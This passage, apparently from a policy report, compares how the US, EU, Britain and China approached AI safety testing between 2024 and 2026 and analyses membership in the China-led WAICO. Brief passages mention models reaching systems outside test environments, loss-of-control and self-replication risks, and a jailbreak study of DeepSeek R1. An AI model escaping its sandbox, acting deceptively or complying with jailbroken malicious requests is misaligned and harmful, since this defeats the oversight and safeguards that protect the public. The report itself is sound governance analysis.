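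The centre then expanded its testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, 2026). These agreements suggest that the centre's new name did not mean the end of frontier testing.

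### What became of the institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's re-election. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its *Mission statement* (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

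A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists public trust, AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities among the reasons for working together. This emphasis on growth fits the first premise.

The network kept working, however. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and finished their first joint guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which recommends that outside evaluators define what an evaluation is meant to find out, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and keep logs. It also recommends capability elicitation, which means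 trying different prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can. A tester who skips this step may report that a model can't help with a cyberattack when a more patient attacker could get it to help.

None of this requires members to test anything, and the guidance would be as useful for a commercial product as for a dangerous model. Still, the United States remained a member throughout, and the network built partly on guidance from the American standards agency. Washington was hostile to global governance but still took part in technical work among the network's ten members, which do not include China.

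### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union is the clearest exception to the first premise, that the West turned away from safety. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, within the period the premise describes.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model against theft. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four risks that every such developer has to examine: chemical,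 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

The EU also moved towards growth in these years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties mostly concern the reliability of products. The Commission left in place the main duties on severe risks from general-purpose models. The EU's record is mixed if both sets of duties count as "safety", but on frontier safety alone it did more after 2024 than before.

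### Washington's return to frontier testing in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI that Cameron described as a sharp change of course (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid worries that it would make American AI less competitive (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026).

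The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a classified procedure for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model under development has reached that level. If it has, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose some of those partners together so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

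Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in it authorises a licence or permit for releasing a model, so a bad result would not allow officials to stop a launch. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so the test is narrower than the one in the EU's code.

The framework that followed in August is secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the tests are or how many developers take part.

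The White House later addressed a wider range of risks. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to let outside auditors check the controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for finishing the audits.

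American policy on frontier safety weakened in 2025 and recovered in 2026, at least in what officials announced. It weakened less than the speeches suggested, because the institute survived. The recovery is also easy to overstate, because the government still can't require testing.

### What Chinese officials proposed

The Action Plan goes further on safety than China's earlier statements. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, lists proposals in the plan for risk assessment and emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more research on how to interpret models, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The most practical idea is a set of shared testing platforms, which would let a developer test a model once and have regulators in other countries accept the results. But the plan names no body to run the platforms or carry out the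 other proposals.

Other signs of concern appeared at the World AI Conference where China released the plan. For the first time, one of the main sessions dealt explicitly with safety. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy for information technology, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems that manage their own training could move beyond human control.

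It is less clear that the Chinese government's position had changed. Concordia AI found Premier Li Qiang's main messages very similar to those of the year before. It also counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 conference, compared with 15 in 2024, out of more than a hundred.

Chinese texts had also paired safety with development from the beginning. The 2023 Initiative asked countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". This weakens the second premise, because a government that has always asked for both can talk more about one in a given year without changing its policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how leaders judge the country's technology and economy. If that is right, more attention to safety in one year may not last.

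Xi's speech at the July 2026 conference offers little support for the second premise. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, collects three experts' reactions to the launch of WAICO. In their accounts of the speech and the launch, Xi praised the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and offered developing countries training, cooperation centres and an AI-based weather-warning system. None of the three mentions a proposal on severe risks from advanced models, though they were writing about the new organisation and did not need to cover the whole speech.

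One of them, Veronika Blablová, argues that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to states that lack them. This capacity building may prevent some harm, since a country with its own experts is better able to notice a faulty system, but it does not show whether a new model can help build a weapon.

The enthusiasm for open source is also hard to reconcile with frontier safety. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody later finds a dangerous ability. This matters little for weak models but a great deal for very capable ones, and Chinese companies are now releasing some of the strongest open models. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that month that employees of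 OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories wanted Washington to help control the pace of the AI race, while China was betting on open-source models.

### China's safety association

In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The fullest account of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

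They trace the association to scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Invitations abroad, including to Bletchley, gave this group standing in China. Its best-known members are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is stronger language than the Bletchley Declaration used for the same fears.

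The association's work is mostly diplomatic. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter article based on the same research, adds that the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

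A Chinese planning official has since confirmed that it has government support. Singer and colleagues think the support probably comes more from China's wish to take part in global discussions than from worry about catastrophe. They may be right, but a state that joins a discussion for prestige still has to send people who understand the subject, and those people then gain influence at home. The researchers saw a speech by Xi in the first half of 2025 as a possible sign of this.

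The body's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and calls it a research network.

### Two Chinese frameworks for AI risk

Two documents with similar names cover risk in more detail. The one from the state's regulatory system, the AI Safety Governance Framework, was published in September 2024 by a national committee on cybersecurity standards, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It covers frontier safety, reliability and control of information in a single list of risks. The list separates risks inherent in the technology, such as opaque algorithms and poor data, from those that come from using it. The second group includes fraud, help with weapons, AI that escapes human control, and the use of AI to spread content that disturbs "social order".

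The September 2025 revision of the framework gave more weight to loss of control and made preventing it part of a guiding principle. It also added the risks of open-source models and proposed grading risks by a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use. The revision is the best evidence that official Chinese thinking moved towards frontier safety after 2024. However, the framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

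Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. It is much closer to what Western laboratories publish. Under the framework, developers identify a severe risk, look for early warning signs of it in their models, and set a red line that no model may cross. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control.

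The two organisations also applied their framework, which makes it more persuasive than a declaration. They evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, but many reached the warning zone for persuasion and manipulation. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign of convergence with British and American evaluations. Concordia AI calls the framework China's first comprehensive one of its kind, but it co-wrote the framework, so the claim deserves some caution. Neither organisation can make other Chinese developers use the framework.

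### What China requires of developers

Chinese law does require companies to test some models before release, but the regulator's newer standards, in force since November 2025, put political security first. Companies must file these models with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before legally launching them in China, as China Media Project explains.

Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. China Media Project infers that the standards probably also show what China means by safety in the pledge. That goes a little far, because large companies would be likely to take part in both, and a company can help write censorship rules while also worrying about weapons. The Shanghai laboratory's tests for self-replication, for example, would be of no use to a censor. But the comparison does show that the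 state enforces safety mainly as content control. A Chinese developer may lose its permission to operate if its chatbot discusses forbidden history, but it risks little by skipping a test for biological weapons.

Evidence about the models themselves is thinner and mostly comes from China's rivals. In September 2025 the American centre reported that, under a common jailbreaking method (a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. The centre works for a government that wants to discourage the use of Chinese AI, and the model is now old. Blablová also cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but said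 compliance was patchy everywhere.

### Which governments moved

The first premise, that the West turned from safety to growth, is true of the summit series and the G7, where growth replaced severe risks at the centre of the agenda. It fits the United States in 2025 better than in 2026. Britain dropped its work on bias but continued its work on frontier safety, which narrowed its programme but was hardly a turn to growth. The premise is false for the EU.

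The second premise is true only to a modest extent. Since 2024, Chinese institutions have written more precise texts about catastrophic risk and published their own tests, and the state has allowed a group of worried experts to represent the country abroad. But the state has not made frontier testing compulsory, and its diplomacy in 2026 prioritized spreading AI. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that AI safety research and policy were still far less mature in China than in the United States.

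China and the West therefore did not trade places. Chinese researchers moved closer to a position that Western testers had mostly kept, while politicians on both sides talked more about growth. The institutional gap is still wide. The Shanghai laboratory can run British testing software on its models, but no Chinese body belongs to the network where nine governments and the EU agree on how to interpret such tests.

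## Who may join and who has joined

Kenya belongs to the international network of testing institutes and is also a founding member of WAICO. Such double memberships matter because a government that belongs to both Western-led and Chinese-led forums has a reason to keep their rules compatible. How common they are depends partly on the forums' entry rules, which differ more between the two sides than the declarations do.

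### Five kinds of entry rule

GPAI admits governments that share certain values. Its founders declared in 2020 that they would support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) calls joining such a body "a declaration of political kinship". In practice, GPAI has applied this condition loosely enough to admit India, Turkey, Serbia and Senegal.

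Joining the OECD is harder than adhering to its AI Principles. Every existing member must agree to admit a country, and OECD committees first examine the country's laws and economic policies, usually for years. Its economic standing also matters a great deal. A non-member can adhere to the AI Principles if the OECD approves, as Brazil and Egypt have done.

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain decided who could attend. It invited China against the wishes of some in its own governing party, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Such an invitation covers only one meeting, and the next host can draw up a different list. Six months later in Seoul, China did not join the leaders' session or its declaration.

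The Hiroshima Process Friends Group is for countries outside the G7 that support the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched it at the OECD in May 2024. These countries can discuss how to apply the texts, but the G7 had written them before the group was launched.

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that any state can join WAICO. Members don't need any particular form of government, so Brazil and Belarus can both join. The organisation's Council may also admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

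Even this rule excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan takes part in APEC, which admits "economies", but China regards it as part of its own territory and would not accept it as a state.

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared fifteen AI institutions and texts in June 2026, a month before the signing in Shanghai. They rated how open each one was to members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. They also scored its priorities by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored 1 for membership and +2 for priorities, GPAI scored 0.5 and −1, and the G7 process scored 0.3 and −1.5. The team concluded that no existing organisation combined open entry and no values test with an agenda built around development.

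Their own scores suggest a narrower gap. The recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also has the top scores for breadth and development, and it scores +1 on priorities. It differs from WAICO mainly in being grounded in human rights. The researchers had only China's proposal to work from, so WAICO's perfect score for breadth reflects who could join rather than who did.

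### How many governments take part

| Forum or text | Participants | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | 14 countries and the EU | June 2020 |
| GPAI after its merger with the OECD's work | 44 countries | July 2024 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 |
| OECD AI Principles | 47 adherents, including the EU | May 2024 |
| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | 49 countries and regions | May 2024 |
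| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | 21 May 2024 |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | 22 May 2024 |
| Paris statement | About 60 signatories | February 2025 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations | February 2026 |
| WAICO | 29 countries | 16 July 2026 |
| WAICO | 37 countries | 31 July 2026 |
| WAICO | 38 countries | 9 November 2026 |

These numbers reflect different degrees of commitment. A minister can endorse a summit declaration quickly, whereas WAICO's founders signed a treaty that requires ratification. Still, the New Delhi Declaration, from a summit whose host controlled the invitations, has more than twice as many names as WAICO, which is open to every state. The entry rule alone is therefore a poor guide to how many governments will take part.

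The 29 governments that signed on 16 July included 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports eight more signatories, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and the acting head of its embassy signed for Vietnam.

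The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave a total of 38 members at a briefing on 9 November but did not list them (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). The two rounds of signing in July account for 37, so the counts below leave out the 38th.

A Chinese exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is somewhat high. On recent population figures, they have about two-fifths of the world's people, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

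### The countries that had no part in earlier forums

In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, published a count that diplomats have quoted ever since. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles
- the G20's principles
- a GPAI ministerial declaration
- a statement by G7 ministers
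- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul ministers' statement
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law

Of the UN's 193 members, seven took part in all of the initiatives, 68 in only some, and 118 in none.

Only the seven G7 members could have taken part in all the initiatives, because one of them was a G7 statement. The figure of seven is therefore less damning than it seems. The figure of 118 is more informative, because several of the initiatives were open to non-members or invited many guests. Most of the 118 are developing countries.

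Participation has widened since 2024. More countries signed on at the later summits, and the Paris statement alone added newcomers such as Cambodia and Kazakhstan. The UN's new dialogue is open to every member state. WAICO recruited heavily among the countries that had been left out.

Nine of WAICO's 37 signatories had taken part in at least one of the seven earlier initiatives: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Serbia, Georgia, Senegal and Kenya. The other 28 are among the 118 countries that had taken part in none. WAICO has therefore signed up about 24% of the countries outside the earlier initiatives, but only 12% of those that had taken part. At least 89 of the 118 have joined neither WAICO nor any of the seven initiatives, even if the unnamed 38th member is one of the 118.

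### Where the memberships overlap

Three of the 37 signatories belonged to GPAI before its merger: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. The merger brought in all the OECD's members, but none of the 37 is an OECD member, so the number stays at three. Brazil and Indonesia have opened talks on joining the OECD. Of the 47 adherents to the OECD Principles in May 2024, only Brazil is among the 37 signatories.

The count probably also includes Serbia, Kenya, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam, which appear to belong to the Friends Group. The group's membership has grown since its launch, and this part of the count is less certain than the rest. The table shows the six countries whose ties differ most.

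| Country | Signed WAICO agreement | GPAI | OECD Principles | Friends Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16 July | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Serbia | 16 July | Yes | No | Probably |
| Indonesia | 16 July | No | No | Probably not |
| Laos | 16 July | No | No | Probably |
| Brunei | 31 July | No | No | Probably |
| Vietnam | 31 July | No | No | Probably |

The confirmed overlap is three of 37 countries, or 8%. Including the Friends Group raises it to seven, or about one in five. The summits overlap somewhat more with WAICO. China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, and at least nine of the 37 signed the Paris statement, but these were single meetings, not standing memberships.

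Brazil has the most ties to the Western-led forums of any WAICO founder. It may have joined more for economic reasons than on principle. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) points to Brazil's growing cooperation with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Brazil can pursue both Chinese investment and OECD membership, as neither side has so far made it choose.

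In September 2024, Georgia was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention, which is based on human rights and democracy. Less than two years later, it also signed the WAICO agreement, which, according to SESEC, is based on national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

Kazakhstan is the best evidence that the blocs are not exclusive, though it appears in none of the three columns. On 25 June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, in Washington. It was the first country in its region to join, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister in charge of AI, signed for Kazakhstan. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

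Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia (Caixin Global, 2026). If the United States or China demanded exclusive loyalty, it would probably do so over chips before declarations of principle. Neither country appears to have stopped Kazakhstan from working with the other.

These cases show that neither side forbids its members to join the other. They do not show that most governments move freely between the two, since about thirty of the 37 have no standing tie to GPAI, the OECD Principles or the Friends Group. Most of those thirty had never taken part in any of the seven initiatives that the UN experts counted, so the low overlap does not show that they chose against the West. WAICO may have been the first AI body to court them.

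The choices of governments that are free to join either track would be a better measure of rivalry. Of the 28 countries that belonged to GPAI before its merger, three have joined WAICO, and none appears to have left GPAI to do so. This has been an easy test so far, because governments can readily belong to both while membership in one requires nothing that the other forbids.

### What WAICO's open door has achieved

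At the launch in Shanghai, António Guterres said of AI governance that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported. Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to that demand. They have a strong point, because G7 governments can choose to join WAICO, whereas China could hardly join a partnership founded on shared democratic values. An organisation with no political test for membership is a real improvement for countries shut out of the older forums.

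Although G7 countries may join, none was among the first 29 signatories and none signed in the second round. Without the United States, Japan or any EU member, the organisation cannot set rules for the whole world on its own. Most of the companies that build the most advanced models are also outside its members' jurisdiction, with Chinese companies the main exception.

Many developing countries have not joined WAICO either. The 37 signatories include 13 of Africa's 54 states, but not Nigeria, Egypt or Rwanda. Five of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean signed, but Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Colombia did not. The share was higher in Southeast Asia, where seven of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN signed. Only eleven of the 44 countries then on the UN's list of least developed countries signed.

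Some of these governments may be undecided rather than opposed. WAICO is less than five months old, and GPAI also began small before it doubled in size. Thailand, for example, is keeping its options open. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and, as Caixin Global reports, welcomed Chinese help against online fraud, but Thailand did not sign in July.

China offers poorer countries practical reasons to join. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. The training Xi offered in July amounts to 5,000 places over five years, according to Caixin Global, and the cooperation centres are to be set up with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. China made these offers to developing countries and their regional bodies in general, so a government might hope to benefit without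 joining.

### India, South Africa and the Gulf states

India's absence stands out most. The other early members of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) all signed on the first day, and Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran had joined them by the end of July. Of the group's ten confirmed members, only India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not signed.

*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons for India's absence from WAICO. This is a commentator's guess, but it is plausible because India has a border dispute with China and had joined Pax Silica in February. The article also faults India for being passive about technology alliances and warns that it could be marginalized. Those claims are harder to accept, given India's part in GPAI and the summits. India has more ties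 to the Western-led forums than any WAICO member except perhaps Brazil, and chairing BRICS in 2026 gives it another channel to Beijing.

South Africa, by contrast, signed up to WAICO on 16 July. It had accepted the G20's principles in 2019 and signed the Paris statement, but it was not a member of GPAI and had not adhered to the OECD Principles. WAICO gives it a place in a standing organisation for AI, which the Western-led track had not done. Neither this signature nor the one in Paris was a rejection of the other side.

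Oman was the only one of the six Arab Gulf monarchies to sign, and its reasons were mostly practical. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that Ali Amer Al Shidhani, who led the Omani delegation, expected membership to strengthen the country's AI capabilities, give it access to new technology and research, and let it contribute to international rules. He also stressed that Oman presents its views at forums "in both the East and the West", and that it had attended the UN's dialogue in Geneva the week before.

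Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have far larger plans for AI, stayed out of WAICO. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Emirates will host the AI summit in 2028. Both also need American licences to buy the advanced chips for their data centres, which gives them a reason not to irritate Washington. That could explain why they stayed out, though this is only an inference. The Emirates also joined Pax Silica in January 2026, but Kazakhstan's example suggests that membership alone would not have kept them out.

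## How far developing countries set the agenda

A government can attend every meeting of a forum without helping to set its agenda. As host of the 2028 summit, the United Arab Emirates will be able to choose the theme and lead the work on the declaration. That probably gives it more influence over the summit than most of WAICO's founders had over the agreement they signed.

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions governments discuss and what wording they start from. It includes the ability to keep a question off the table, which is hard to detect because it leaves no trace in the final text. Five tests help to identify who has this power:

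1. Who proposes the items?
2. Who writes the first draft?
3. Who can block a decision?
4. Who chairs?
5. Who pays?

Governments influence the agenda most by proposing and drafting texts, because everyone else then has to react. A government that can only block texts can't get one it wants. Funding matters more in a permanent organisation than at a summit, since officials who depend on one donor will hesitate to raise a subject the donor dislikes.

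China calls itself a developing country and often speaks for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This section excludes China from "developing countries" because it is one of the two largest producers of AI, and because whether it represents the others is part of the question.

| Test | Bletchley and Seoul | New Delhi | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
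| Proposes items | Britain, later with South Korea | India | China so far |
| Writes the first draft | The hosts | India | Almost certainly China |
| Can block | Nobody formally | Nobody formally | Any member can prevent consensus; more than a third of those voting can defeat a proposal |
| Chairs | The hosts | India | A member elected by the Council |
| Pays | The hosts | India, as host | All members, plus donors the Council accepts |

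### Guests at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain invited Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and several other developing countries to Bletchley, but it had already chosen severe risks from advanced models as the subject. The signatories did welcome policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but only in one sentence of a declaration about those risks. In Seoul, no developing country signed the leaders' declaration, and Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and others joined only the ministers' statement a day later.

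Guey and colleagues rated fifteen AI institutions and texts from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Bletchley scored 0 and Seoul 1. None of the eight Western-led cases scored 2, and six scored 0. Given that sentence, a zero seems slightly too low for Bletchley, but the general pattern is hard to dispute.

Any country invited to Britain's summit could have refused to sign, but that threat gives a country more influence the more the host wants its signature. Losing China's signature would have mattered far more to Britain than losing Rwanda's.

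The narrow agenda is defensible, because few countries build the most advanced models and a meeting about testing them needs those countries most. But the guests had a stake in Britain's subject as well as in the ones it left out, because a disease engineered with a model's help would spread beyond the country whose company trained the model.

### New Delhi under an Indian chair

India organised its summit around seven pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. All except trustworthy systems are about spreading AI or making it cheaper to run.

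The declaration, reproduced in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), also differs from its predecessors in vocabulary. It contains neither "safety" nor "risk", the main concerns at Bletchley, and it omits "human rights", which appears in all three earlier summit declarations. Its passage on security refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The companies' commitments changed too. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a set of "frontier AI commitments" released during the summit emphasised sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in neglected languages. The commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments on risks.

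India also added a promise to respect "national sovereignty", a term from the Chinese declarations that no earlier summit had used. India probably wanted the phrase for its own reasons, which would mean that sovereignty is not just a Chinese demand that other governments repeat. Chinese influence is a less likely explanation because China was "all but absent" from New Delhi, according to Perrigo, and the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, although Chinese diplomats could still have worked on the text from Beijing.

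India had less control over how much governments promised. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text. Under most of the pillars, the signatories only "take note of" or "recognise" items such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses or a playbook on training workers. They set no deadlines and pledged no money. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement may also have depended on keeping the commitments weak. American officials had refused to sign in Paris and rejected global oversight in New Delhi, so they were very unlikely to accept anything firmer and probably limited the text without a formal veto.

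Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that almost all frontier systems come from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so nothing forces those two to coordinate with everyone else. This objection is serious for any summit on controlling advanced models, but weaker for the subjects India picked, because governments can train civil servants or share an AI tool that has worked in their clinics without OpenAI's consent.

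On 20 February 2026, India's technology minister expected at least 70 endorsements of the AI Impact Summit declaration. The government announced 88 the next day, and by 12 March Brookings put the figure at 91. The total includes organisations such as the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes, so fewer than 91 countries have signed.

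India chaired the summit but did not necessarily use that role on behalf of poorer people. The event was largely a trade fair, with up to 300,000 visitors, and AI companies announced deals with Indian firms throughout the week. The Indian lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, electricity and the effect on artists. The declaration covers retraining and energy use but doesn't address who would support workers who lose their jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, was more positive and liked that the summit's slogan made it credible to talk about welfare and happiness.

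India also put little money behind its agenda. In the fiscal year to March 2026, it spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had set aside for AI, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

### What the BRICS governments asked for together

BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of that governance, respect for each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws, and easier access to the technology for developing countries. They also wanted protection against the unauthorised use of data to train AI, including ways to pay the data's owners fairly. Guey and colleagues gave the statement the top score for development. They scored it +2 on priorities, the same as WAICO.

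The BRICS statement is imperfect evidence of what developing countries want. BRICS works by consensus, so China and Russia had to accept every line, and only one of the ten confirmed members, Ethiopia, is on the UN's list of least developed countries. But Brazil ran the negotiations, and India agreed to the result, although it later stayed out of WAICO.

India was more selective elsewhere. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, issued their own AI declaration in 2025. The opening lines in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* name nine of the ten member states, leaving out India.

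Sovereignty and wider access to AI appear in both the Rio statement and the New Delhi Declaration, which strengthens the case that developing countries actually want them. The New Delhi text doesn't mention the UN or paying for training data. It would have been hard to persuade the United States to accept either, though India may have had its own reasons for leaving them out. Paying for data would also cost Chinese developers money, but China could accept the idea in Rio because the statement was not binding.

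### Who wrote WAICO's agreement

China proposed WAICO, and the other founders signed at its invitation. There seems to be no public record of the negotiations, so it is unclear whether any other founder changed the draft. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law who analysed the agreement article by article, calls WAICO "a project devised and so far executed by one state, China". Unless contrary evidence emerges, the answer on the first two tests is China.

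The founders did better on the rules for future decisions. The Council, which makes the decisions, elects its chair at its yearly session, taking fair geographical spread into account. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend.

With all 38 founders voting, a proposal would need 26 votes to pass, and 13 could defeat it. The 37 founders whose names are known include 13 African countries, enough to defeat a Chinese proposal if they voted together. China has no veto over their proposals. This is more formal power than developing countries had at Bletchley or Seoul, but no member has used it yet. China was the first founder to approve the agreement, in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

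WAICO's funding is less settled. Members will pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider their level of development. Other governments, companies and individuals may contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. China's share of the funding is unknown. If China pays for most of the training and staff, poorer members may hesitate to vote against it, whatever the rules allow.

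The agreement's purposes include much of what BRICS leaders had asked for, such as cheaper access, help with skills and support for the UN's work. Magliveras's list of purposes and functions does not include payment for training data. The agreement does provide for a platform to match supply with demand among members, which SESEC names as one of WAICO's three priorities. A ministry could use the platform to find a supplier of crop-monitoring tools, and the supplier would often be Chinese because China has by far the largest AI industry of any member.

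### Promises of help and what has arrived

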